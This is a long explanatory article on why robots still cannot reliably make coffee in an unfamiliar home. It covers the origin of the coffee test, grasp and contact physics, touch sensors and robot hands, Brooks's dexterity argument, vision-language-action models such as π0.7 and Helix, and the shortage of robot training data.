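# Why making coffee in an unfamiliar home is hard for robots, and what that implies about when general-purpose robots will arrive

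## The coffee test and the terms needed to discuss it

The coffee test is a proposed test in which a robot enters a home it has never been in, finds the kitchen, the coffee machine, the coffee and a cup, and makes coffee. Most adults can do this in a friend's house without instruction. Robots have made espresso in kitchens where engineers trained them, but nobody has yet publicly demonstrated one that can reliably make coffee in an unfamiliar home.

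Making coffee is mostly manipulation, which in robotics means changing the position or state of objects by touching them. A home is also an unstructured environment, meaning that nobody arranged it for the robot, and objects, layout and people change without notice. A general-purpose robot is one that does many different physical jobs in places nobody set up for it, without an engineer present. The test interests people because it resembles, on a small scale, what they would want such a robot to do.

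### Where the test came from

The coffee test comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, though he did not propose it as a test. According to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he said in an interview published by *PC World* on 19 July 2007 that he doubted anyone would ever see a robot go into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI, cites the same interview but has him predicting flatly that it would never happen. That difference hardly matters now, but a later one does. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), an investor's blog post, leaves out the house and has Wozniak predicting that robots would never make a cup of coffee. The omission matters because robots already make coffee, and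 Wozniak's point was about making it in an unfamiliar house.

The test itself dates from October 2009, when Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel brought researchers together at the University of Tennessee to draft a roadmap towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with the breadth of human intelligence instead of skill at one task. One participant proposed a "Wozniak Test" and described it in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a post on the Foresight Institute's website. The post presents the task as a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body, after the early theorem in Euclid that separates pupils who can go on from those who can't. By 2012 Adams and colleagues had made the considerably bigger claim that it was a "Turing test equivalent", comparing it to the test in which a machine must pass for human in conversation.

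The rules barely changed between the two texts. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or apartment. It knocks or rings, explains itself to the householder, goes in when invited, finds the kitchen and the equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues also list example tasks, such as following a gesture towards the kitchen, avoiding pets as well as furniture, coping with having knocked at the wrong door, and working out that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator does not.

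The case for treating this as a test of general intelligence is largely economic. Engineers could give the robot a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured, Adams and colleagues concede, but programming the arm movements for each one, on every counter and with every kind of coffee container, would cost too much. The Foresight post makes the point more bluntly: anyone who wanted only coffee would build a coffeemaker into the robot. So the cheapest way to pass, on this view, is to build a machine that can learn household chores in general, much as a ten-year-old could manage most homes after a week of practice in several. (The week is a guess. Neither text reports a trial with children.)

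This argument shows only that shortcuts looked expensive in 2009, not that none exist. MIRI points out that some leading researchers once took human-level chess for a sign of general intelligence, but machines later beat the best players without it. A self-driving car might have looked like another such sign in the 1960s, yet Google built one partly by mapping the roads in fine detail beforehand. A robot could conceivably pass the coffee test in a similar way, using recordings of a huge number of kitchens, and still be unable to do laundry. MIRI ranks the coffee test as probably harder than a 30-minute Turing test, but easier than earning a university degree or doing the jobs that people do for pay.

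Shorter versions have circulated since. Goertzel's wording, which MIRI quotes, omits the front door and the serving, but the robot must still identify the machine, work out the buttons, and find the coffee in the cabinet. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reduces the test to making coffee in "any randomly-chosen home". The random choice is important because a team that picks the home can pick an easy one. Wozniak, initially a doubter, later challenged inventors at a Chicago trade show to build a robot that could walk into his own house and brew a perfect cup (Weber, 2015, *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*). At a later conference, he wanted to design one himself, according to Computerworld New Zealand.

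### The job in twelve steps

The task is short when written as a plan. *ExoPredicator* (2025), a paper on robot planning, breaks coffee-making into formal actions, each with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. Before the robot picks up the jug, its hand must be empty and the jug must be on the table; afterwards, the hand holds the jug. Turning the machine on requires a free hand and a jug in the machine. A computer can put actions like these in order very quickly. An unfamiliar kitchen is hard because "pick up the jug" assumes that the robot has found the jug and can close its hand on it.

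*Being-0* (2025), a system for controlling a humanoid robot, divides the job in a similar way: walk to the machine, set the cup on it, and choose a drink on its display. That robot worked in a laboratory room and had a semantic map, which labels what is where. A visitor to an unfamiliar home has no such map, so the job takes about twelve steps. The variations in the table come from general familiarity with kitchens, not from a survey.

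| Step | What varies between homes |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the kitchen | Floor plan, stairs, thresholds, closed doors, people and pets in the way |
| 2. Identify the machine | Pod, drip or espresso machine, stovetop pot, or just a kettle and a jar; on the counter or put away; plugged in or not |
| 3. Open a cupboard or drawer | Handle, knob or push latch; side of the hinge; stiffness; child locks |
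| 4. Find the coffee | Which cupboard, or the fridge; tin, jar, clipped bag or loose pods; labels in another language |
| 5. Take a cup | Size, shape, weight, handle; in a stack, on a hook, behind glasses, in the dishwasher |
| 6. Fill the tank | Removable tank or fixed lid; position of the level mark; type of tap; dishes in the sink |
| 7. Insert a pod or filter | Lever, drawer or basket; which way round the pod goes; filter size; how much ground coffee |
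| 8. Set the cup under the spout | Height of the spout, width of the tray, a mug too tall to fit |
| 9. Press the right control | Button, dial or touchscreen; words or icons; a tap or a long press; warm-up before the control responds |
| 10. Notice a fault | Blinking lights with different meanings; empty tank, full waste bin, jammed pod, coffee on the counter |
| 11. Finish to taste | When to stop; milk, sugar, and where the household keeps them |
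| 12. Carry the full cup | How full and how hot; rugs, steps and doors; a clear place to put it down |

The steps depend on one another. A wrong identification at step 2 spoils steps 6, 7 and 9, and a tall mug from step 5 becomes a problem only at step 8. Individual steps are also more complicated than they seem. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes a test of step 9 alone, with the machine and cup already in place. The robot must press a button to start the coffee and again to stop it, while the room brightens or dims, light falls from the side, or a brief flash changes how the button looks.

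### Why a robot barista does not pass

Coffee vending machines have existed since 1947, but nobody considers them robots that can make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Engineers put the water, coffee, cups and controls in fixed positions inside one cabinet. The customer walks to the machine and carries the cup away.

A robot barista looks more like a candidate because it has arms. *An egg-shaped coffee-serving robot is competing with Brooklyn’s baristas* (Pastis, 2023) describes ADAM, a robot made by the Nevada company Richtech Robotics that cost the café roughly $200,000. ADAM receives orders from a touchscreen. It takes cups, fills them, mixes in ingredients and hands over drinks, all from a fixed place on a counter, though Pastis had to add his own milk. Employees clean it and help it, and one of the owners said the shop could do nothing without people.

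ADAM physically performs some of the twelve steps. But the owners laid out the shop around the robot, so it doesn't have to find the kitchen, identify an unfamiliar machine or open a stranger's cupboards. It also cannot leave the counter.

### Moravec's paradox

Hardly any of the twelve steps feels difficult to a person. The mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for robots is known as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

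As evidence, Moravec (1991) recalled in *The Universal Robot* that when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

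Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain came to do both efficiently, and people don't notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so people do it badly and it feels hard. Moravec called the position "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms", and it does seem to be a rationalization, fitted to the observation after the fact. He also estimated, by scaling up from the retina, that matching a whole brain would take about ten trillion operations a second. A single modern graphics chip exceeds that, yet robots still struggle with cupboards, so a lack of computing power cannot have been the only problem.

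The paradox remains a conjecture. The researcher Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has ever tested it. Testing it would mean scoring a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI. He argues that AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, and pass over those that are easy for both (judging how bright an image is) or hard for both (predicting stock prices). Leaving out those two groups makes difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look inversely related. Narayanan also points out that computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved suddenly around 2012 because of deep learning. Robotics could improve suddenly too, so he regards the paradox as false comfort for anyone counting on slow progress there.

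This objection is strong against the paradox as a law for ranking future breakthroughs, but weaker against the narrower historical point that programs played good chess well before robots could handle the pieces. For coffee, the same essay's distinction between closed domains, which have fully specified rules, and open ones may be more useful. ADAM's counter is close to a closed domain and a stranger's kitchen is an open one, although many of the hand movements are the same.

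### How people train and describe robots

A policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. To make a policy for step 6, filling the tank, a company might begin with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while the system records the camera images and the movements. Imitation learning then trains the policy to copy those demonstrations. The company can also use fine-tuning, which means taking a general model that has already learned from many tasks and training it further on data from one task, robot or place. Companies also use teleoperation to do the work itself, so a person may be controlling the robot in a film that shows it making coffee.

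Transfer means keeping a learned skill when the objects, place, task or robot changes. A zero-shot test uses no training data from the test setting, but the term means little unless we know exactly what was new. For example, a policy tested in a new home may have been trained on thousands of attempts with the same model of coffee machine.

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task, unless the experimenters say they gave partial credit. An intervention is any human help during a trial, whether in person or remote. For example, a remote operator who takes over for ten seconds to free a jammed pod has intervened, even if nobody in the video touches anything.

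### Once, reliably, somewhere new

"A robot can make coffee" may mean that it did so once, that it does so nearly every time, or that it does so in a kitchen it has never been in, and these are very different claims.

A genuine film of a robot working unassisted is evidence of one success. A speaker on HRI Podcast's *Where Are The Robots We Were Promised* (2024) said that Boston Dynamics' dancing and parkour robots fail a hundred times before the take the company posts. The hundred is not an exact count, but a robot that usually fails can still produce a successful film if it tries enough times. If a policy succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a success rate of 5%, fifty attempts give about a 92% chance of at least one success.

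Measuring reliability requires counting failures over many trials. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 26%. Few people would accept that rate from a machine that carries hot liquid past their children. Moravec was already complaining in 1991 about methods that produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

A robot has to be tested in many homes to show that it can work in a new one, and even a thousand cups made in the same kitchen don't show this. A robot might be reliable in its own kitchen but fail everywhere else, or it might cope with every kitchen but drop one cup in three. Gunz quotes a strict version of the coffee test that requires a robot to make a cup, without any mistakes, in each of three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. Three is still a small sample, since a robot that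 managed a faultless run in four homes out of five would pass about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

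## Why physical contact is hard: forces, hands and touch

Most of the twelve steps in making coffee require the robot to push, grip or twist something. An error of two millimetres hardly matters while the arm moves through empty air, but once the hand touches a mug, the same error may make it push hard enough to knock the mug over or grip too weakly to hold it.

### When a grasp slips

Engineers usually describe friction with a rule named after the eighteenth-century physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb. Two surfaces don't slide against each other as long as

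*T* ≤ *μ* × *N*

where *N* is the force pressing them together, *T* is the force along the surface, and *μ* is the coefficient of friction, which depends on the two materials and on whether they are wet. All the forces that a fingertip can exert on a mug without sliding form a cone around the line perpendicular to the mug's surface. This is the friction cone, and its half-angle is arctan *μ*, or about 27° when *μ* is 0.5. A grasp holds if the fingers can balance the weight, and any other load, with forces that all lie inside their cones. If the load demands a force outside a finger's cone, that finger slides.

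For example, a full 0.6 kg mug weighs 5.9 N. Two fingertips pinching it from opposite sides must each support about 2.9 N, so with *μ* = 0.5 each has to squeeze with at least 5.9 N. If the mug is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, each has to squeeze with at least 14.7 N. A robot that squeezed with 8 N would hold the dry mug and drop the wet one, though the two might look the same to a camera. The robot can't always squeeze hard, because a paper cup would buckle. Coulomb's rule is also an approximation. Many surfaces resist more before they start to slide than afterwards, so a mug that has begun to slip tends to keep slipping.

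### How a position error becomes a force

Many robot arms behave roughly like springs. The further an obstacle holds the hand from its commanded position, the harder the motors push:

force = stiffness × error

If a robot arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre is told to move to a point 2 mm below the surface of a countertop, it presses on the countertop with 10 N, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Compliance, meaning deliberate give in the arm or hand, reduces that force. Engineers can add it with springs and soft fingertips, or by programming the motors to push back less.

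| Stiffness | Force from a 2 mm error | Force from a 1 cm error | Sag under a 0.6 kg mug, if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 N/m | 1 N | 5 N | 12 mm |
| 5,000 N/m | 10 N | 50 N | 1.2 mm |
| 50,000 N/m | 100 N | 500 N | 0.1 mm |

The last column shows the drawback of compliance, which is that a soft arm droops under a load unless the controller knows the weight and corrects for it. A soft fingertip on a stiffer arm is often a good compromise. A fingertip of 1,000 N/m on an arm of 5,000 N/m has a combined stiffness of about 833 N/m, so the 2 mm error produces only 1.7 N.

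An error of 1 cm is realistic. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are precise to about 1–3 cm. That is precise enough for folding a towel but not for inserting a coffee pod.

Tests of compliant hands support the arithmetic. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that a gripper with adjustable stiffness had 60% higher success than a rigid one at putting a peg in a hole. In MIT's *Robotic palm mimics human touch*, researchers pressed painted shapes against four artificial palms, and the palm with give in both its structure and its gel surface gripped best. They judged this partly from the area the paint covered, which is a fairly indirect measure of whether the palm would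 keep hold of a mug.

### Why contact is abrupt and hard to simulate

When a robot moves its arm through free air, a small change in the command causes a small change in the movement. When the arm touches something, a small change can have a much larger effect. The force is zero until the surfaces meet and may reach tens of newtons within a few millimetres. Each contact can be open, sticking or sliding, and different equations apply in each case, so four contacts have 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. If a coffee pod arrives half a millimetre to one side, it may land on the rim instead of dropping in, and the robot then has to change everything it does next.

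Contact also leaves little time to react. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, and in that time a hand moving at 10 cm per second travels 3.3 mm. If the contact has a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, that adds about 17 N of force before the next picture arrives. This is one reason for giving robots a separate, faster layer of control. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American company Figure, the software for its humanoid robot has one network that sets joint positions 200 times a second and another below it that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. At the same speed and stiffness, 200 updates a second would cut the added force to 2.5 N per update.

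Simulating contact is hard for related reasons. A programmer can treat each contact as a very stiff spring, but a 100-gram object on a spring of 100,000 N/m vibrates so quickly that a common, simple method of calculation becomes unstable with time steps longer than 2 milliseconds. Softer springs allow longer steps, but then objects sink into each other. Treating objects as perfectly rigid avoids both problems, but rigid bodies with Coulomb friction sometimes have several possible motions or none. Every method also needs values for friction and stiffness, which nobody has measured for the particular objects in an unfamiliar kitchen, such as the lid of a coffee jar.

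Practice in simulation can still work. Smith recounts in *Handle with care* that in 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. But the engineers knew which object the hand would hold, so they could model it in advance.

### Contact in the kitchen

An espresso machine holds the ground coffee in a portafilter, a metal basket with a handle. To lock it in, you lift it against the machine, line up its lugs with the slots and turn the handle until a rubber gasket seals. If the portafilter is slightly tilted, the lugs jam. How far to turn the handle depends on how worn the gasket is, so people stop when they feel enough resistance. They may also steady a light machine with the other hand, because turning the handle can drag the machine along the counter.

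Compliance can be a disadvantage when the robot pulls off a stuck lid. Suppose the lid gives way at a pull of 20 N. An arm with a stiffness of 500 N/m will by then be 4 cm short of its commanded position, and it will jump about that far when the lid comes free, possibly scattering the coffee. At 5,000 N/m, it would jump only about 4 mm. So the same arm should be soft when it feels for the edge of the lid and stiff when it pulls, and the robot needs a way to tell when to switch.

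A paper filter takes hardly any force to lift, but it bends wherever the robot touches it. To take one from a stack, the robot's finger must grip the top filter more strongly than the filter below does. If two stick together, they look like one from above.

Pouring is hard to control because the jug becomes lighter, its centre of mass moves, and the stream lands in a different place as the flow slows. A robot carrying the full cup is then limited in how quickly it can speed up or stop. An acceleration of 1 m/s² tilts the surface of the liquid by about 6°, which raises the coffee at one edge of an 8 cm mug by 4 mm. Coffee in such a mug also sloshes three or four times a second, and regular jolts near that rate make the waves grow.

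Many depth cameras estimate distance from the light that a surface returns. Glass lets much of that light through, and polished steel reflects the rest of the kitchen, so the measured surface may be centimetres from the real one. A robot relying on that measurement can push too hard when it makes contact. Even with a perfect camera, the hand blocks the view at the moment of grasping, as Zaki Hussein, head of the touch-sensing company Touchlab, explains in Smith's article.

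### What touch gives people

When a mug starts to slip, a person can feel it and tighten their grip before the mug visibly moves. About 17,000 nerve fibres for touch serve the palm side of each hand, according to *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020). Adding up the paper's figures for the four main types gives roughly 250 fibres per square centimetre at the fingertip and fewer than 60 in the palm. Slightly more than half the fibres respond only while the skin is moving, and the rest also respond to steady pressure or stretch. The most common type connects to endings called Meissner corpuscles, which detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

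Experiments with local anaesthetic suggest how much touch matters. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way, and takes about four times as long. The films show only one person.

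Larger experiments found milder effects. Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, numbed the thumb, index and middle finger of eleven volunteers, who then moved metal pegs 6 mm wide in and out of holes 6.5 mm wide. All of them finished the task, but they were slower, used different forces and watched their hands more closely, using vision to replace some of the missing touch. Among the five people in the first experiment, the eyes normally led the hand by about 159 milliseconds when placing pegs, but by only 73 milliseconds after numbing.

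*Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* describes another experiment, in which people with numbed fingers lifted a 665-gram device without dropping it. They gripped it about as hard as before but controlled force and twist less well. Permanent and more extensive loss appears to cause more difficulty. In *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019), three people who had lost such sensation throughout the arm all reported difficulty with everyday manual tasks.

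So people can do some precise work without feeling their fingertips, at least slowly. This doesn't show that a robot could do the same with cameras alone, because the volunteers could still sense the position of their fingers and the effort of their muscles, and they had used hands with working touch all their lives.

### Sensors and hands for robots

According to Pei, the cheapest common kind of robot touch sensor is a skin whose electrical resistance changes under pressure, while other skins use capacitance or magnets. The most detailed kind uses a small camera inside the fingertip to film a soft gel as it deforms. According to *Tactile Robotics* (2025), the idea dates from 1966, but research on it grew quickly only from the mid-2010s.

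Xiaomi advertises 1,500 sensing points on its robotic hand, about a tenth of the number of touch fibres in a human hand. The comparison is rough because sensing points and nerve fibres don't measure the same thing. More sensing points also may not help much. Pei cites a study in which researchers cut the sensors on one hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance.

Wear may be a bigger problem for touch sensors than sensing fine detail. In *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson (2026) pressed a probe into camera-based sensors 45 times a minute with a force of 39 N, and separately held sensors against a sanding drum. The surfaces of two commercial models, GelSight Mini and DIGIT, broke after 25–35 minutes of pressing (roughly 1,100 to 1,600 presses) and after less than half a minute of sanding. Their own fingertip, which has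 a polyurethane film over the gel, lasted two to three hours of sanding, and all nine examples still worked when the pressing stopped after five to eight days. The fingertip could also show the raised lettering on a coin. Its designers ran these tests, which were deliberately harsh and don't predict how long it would last in a kitchen.

Robot hands have become much cheaper. The figures below come from Pei's survey, except Honda's, which Honda published. Nearly all of them originally came from manufacturers, and the prices don't all cover the same parts.

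| Hand | Independently driven joints | Touch sensing | Claimed durability | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | Several options | Not given | Over $100,000 |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | Not given | Over 300,000 cycles | About $16,000 |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | On the Pro version | Not given | About $6,500 |
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | Not given | Not given | About $930 |
| Honda multi-fingered hand | 16 | 288 channels, plus a force sensor in each fingertip | 450,000 cycles, of which 24,000 lifting 5 kg | Not given |

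Pei calls durability the binding constraint. Companies that install robots report that certain widely used hands break after picking up a 5 kg object only about 50 times. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles would reach its rating in one or two months. Pei warns that this calculation can't be used to predict when a hand will need replacing, because the loads in the tests differ from those in a warehouse. The figures are less worrying for a home, where a robot making an assumed 300 grasps a day would take almost three years to reach 300,000 cycles.

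Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Lee, 2026, *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*). He says many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. Boston Dynamics makes a hand with three fingers and a thumb, so he is also defending his company's choice.

### Brooks's argument about dexterity

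Brooks argues that better hands won't be enough, because the companies building humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data. He considers three successes of end-to-end learning, in which a system learns the whole path from input to output: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In his view, none of them truly began with raw input. Speech engineers first split sound into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from telephone networks. Image networks look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, an idea from research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text as word fragments. Engineers could build these front ends because people had long known how to record, store and transmit sound, pictures and writing.

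Brooks says that nobody has comparable technology for touch, which human dexterity depends on. In 2025 Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids on video of people doing tasks, which records how the hands move but not what they feel. Brooks considers this approach "an expensive mistake". He adds that the companies may also be learning the wrong thing, because their policies react to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

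The claim about missing data is strong because a hand squeezing a mug with 6 N looks much the same on video as one squeezing with 15 N. Rich Walker, director of the company that makes the Shadow hand, says in Smith's article that vision researchers had YouTube, but there is no such collection for touch. Touch data is also hard to share because, as Pei notes, robot hands use so many different sensors that recordings from one are difficult to reuse on another.

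Brooks's claim that learning needs a specially engineered front end is weaker. It generalizes from three cases, at least one of which has changed. Vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020, do well without the built-in pattern search he describes, although they still cut the picture into patches. A robot could also learn about forces by practising with its own sensors, even if it first learned the movements from video. Brooks praises an MIT project in which a person does a task while wearing a device linked to a robot hand. The person feels the forces at the joints while the robot's touch sensors record. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

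### The replies and what they leave open

One response is to put cameras where the hand can't block them. Figure 03, the robot that Figure introduced shortly after Brooks's essay, has a camera in each palm, which Figure says keeps objects in view when the robot reaches into a cabinet. That helps the robot find a mug behind glasses. But a camera can measure force only if something visibly bends, and a stiff lid looks the same under 5 N as under 15 N until it moves.

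Fingertip sensors address Brooks's point more directly. Figure concluded that existing ones couldn't withstand real use and built its own, which it says can detect the force of a three-gram weight. Its newer policy takes these readings as input, so Figure no longer relies on vision alone. In Figure's videos, the robot unscrews a bottle cap, picks a pill out of a box, pushes 5 ml from a syringe and takes small metal parts from a pile. These tasks are much closer to opening a coffee jar than folding towels is. However, Figure gives no success rates or number of attempts, and no comparison with the sensors switched off, so we can't tell how much touch contributed. Pei cites a different project, MILE, in which camera-based fingertip sensors raised success by 25% on average. Neither result shows whether a skill learned with one type of sensor would still work with another type, or after a year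 of handling wet mugs.

Robots can also estimate force without skin. When a finger meets resistance, its motors draw more current and its tendons stretch. Pei describes one hand that estimates force this way with errors below 0.2 N. That may well be enough for pressing a button or noticing that a drawer has reached its stop. It works less well for locating a contact on the finger or sensing the first tiny slip, because the motors register only the combined effect of everything touching the hand.

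The last reply is that many useful tasks don't need touch at all. Holson, who largely agrees with Brooks, explains that towel folding works with a simple gripper because the robot only has to pinch, pull and let go, the forces are low, and a camera can check the grasp. Some ways of making coffee are nearly as easy. A robot could lift a mug by its handle, drop a pod into a wide opening and press a large button without human-like dexterity, so Brooks could be right about dexterity and a robot could still make coffee in many homes. But in the coffee test the robot has to use whatever equipment the householder owns, and a robot that relied on easy equipment would fail in homes with a tight lid, a stack of paper filters or a portafilter.

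## How current robot models work and what data they learn from

Engineers can't write a separate program for every lid, filter and portafilter, so many robot companies now train one large policy on many tasks and hope it will also work with equipment it has never handled. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers make a VLA by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it further to output robot movements.

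*π0.7* (April 2026), by Ai, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, describes in detail how one VLA works. Physical Intelligence is an American company that develops general-purpose software for robots.

### One cycle of control

Suppose someone asks a two-armed robot running π0.7 to make coffee. The model receives a written prompt, the positions of the robot's joints, and current and recent images from up to four cameras, usually one at the front and one on each wrist. The recent images go back a few seconds. The model gets no touch data, so it can detect contact only through the images and joint positions.

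A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) processes all this. Physical Intelligence started from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained to connect pictures with words. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", then uses the larger model's internal activations to produce a chunk of 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. For a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, a command contains 14 numbers and a chunk contains 700.

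The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 steps of each chunk, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Then the model produces a new chunk from new images. The calculation takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, and the arm keeps following the old chunk meanwhile. To make the chunks join smoothly, the engineers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training.

If a mug starts to slip just after the model receives camera images, the model may not get new ones for up to 0.5 seconds, and then takes another 0.13 seconds to respond. In that time, a hand moving at 10 cm per second travels about 6 cm, and only a simple, spring-like controller reacts.

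### How flow matching produces a movement

The action expert uses flow matching, a method that can also generate images. It turns random numbers into a plausible movement in a few steps.

A simpler method would train the network to predict one movement by minimizing the squared error, but this can average two good movements into a bad one. Suppose a milk carton stands in front of the coffee machine. In half the demonstrations the hand passes 5 cm to the left of the carton's centre, and in the other half 5 cm to the right. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0 cm, so the robot's hand would knock the carton over.

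For flow matching, engineers take a recorded movement *y* and some random noise *ε*, and mix them:

*x* = (1 − *τ*) × *ε* + *τ* × *y*

As *τ* goes from 0 to 1, *x* moves in a straight line from pure noise to the recorded movement, with velocity *y* − *ε*. The network receives *x*, *τ*, the images and the prompt, and learns to predict that velocity. Many pairs of movement and noise could have produced the same *x*, so the network learns the average velocity over all of them.

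To generate a new movement, the computer starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity. π0.7 does this in five steps, each adding a fifth of the current prediction. In the carton example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a perfectly trained network moves a starting value of 0.5 cm to 0.4, 1.0, 2.3, 3.7 and finally 5.0 cm, so the hand passes on the right. A start at −0.5 cm ends at −5.0 cm, on the left. The starting noise determines which side the hand passes on, but the hand almost always goes round the carton. The real model does this for all the numbers in the chunk together. Its predictions also depend on the steps the robot is about to execute, so that the next chunk doesn't switch sides.

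### Choosing the next subtask

"Make coffee" is too vague to determine the robot's next second of movement, so a higher-level policy with the same architecture breaks the task into subtasks. It takes in the images, the overall task and the list of earlier subtasks, and outputs the next subtask as text, such as "open the upper left cabinet". A person can give these instructions instead, which Ai and colleagues call coaching. Training the higher-level policy on the recorded instructions can then let the robot do the new task without a coach.

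An instruction like "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where the gripper should hold the handle. So a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see at the end of the subtask, including the gripper's position. The generator learned from web images and videos of people as well as from robot data, so it can sometimes depict a step that is missing from the robot data. It makes new images when the subtask changes or after four seconds. This takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips, while the robot keeps moving. A subgoal image can show where a lid should end up, but not how hard to turn it.

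π0.7's prompt also contains grades. Physical Intelligence trained the model on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good ones, and labelled each attempt with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes, at a speed that only about 15% of the recorded attempts matched. This lets the company use data that it would otherwise throw away.

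### Figure's slow and fast systems

Figure's *Helix* describes a VLA that divides the work differently, between two networks. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses them into a list of numbers. A second network, with 80 million parameters, combines this list with the latest images to control the humanoid's upper body 200 times a second. Each network has its own chip inside the robot, so Helix doesn't need a data centre to run.

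Helix's fast network can correct a movement without waiting for the slow one, whereas a robot running π0.7 follows each chunk of actions for up to half a second. But the fast network is less than a tenth the size of π0.7's action expert. Figure also trained Helix with ordinary regression, which can make a model average different ways of doing a task.

Figure built Helix 02 on an existing vision-language model. It started the next version, Helix 2.5, released in September 2026, from random weights and trained it first on recordings of human behaviour, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

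### World-action models

A world-action model is a policy built on a video-generation model, and it predicts future images together with robot movements. While a vision-language model mostly learns how pictures relate to words, a video model has to learn how scenes change, such as how a cupboard door swings on its hinge or how coffee runs out of a tilted jug. Engineers hope the policy will therefore need less robot data, because it mainly has to learn which of the robot's movements cause which changes. π0.7 also uses generated images, but they come from a separate model, and the action expert can work without them.

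The main drawback is that generating images is slow. π0.7's image generator takes about ten times as long as the slowest calculation of a chunk, even when it runs on four times as many chips. A robot that waited for new images before each movement would be too slow to save a slipping mug.

One solution is to use what the video model has learned without having it generate images. In *WLA³*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) combine a vision-language model with a model they first train to predict how visual features will change. They then freeze the second model and pass some of its internal features to the action expert. In their own tests on six real-robot tasks, this policy succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for π0.5, an older VLA from Physical Intelligence. The policies differ in several other ways, including their training data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to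 the world model.

### The 100,000-year data gap

People have to create most robot training data deliberately. Language models could learn from the enormous amount of text already on the internet, but people had no comparable reason to record the forces and joint movements involved in opening a coffee jar. A home video shows the hand and the jar, but not the motor commands a robot would need to produce the same result.

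Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the data shortage in a 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. (A person reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would get through roughly 12.6 trillion words in that time.) The largest dataset of teleoperated robots that he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

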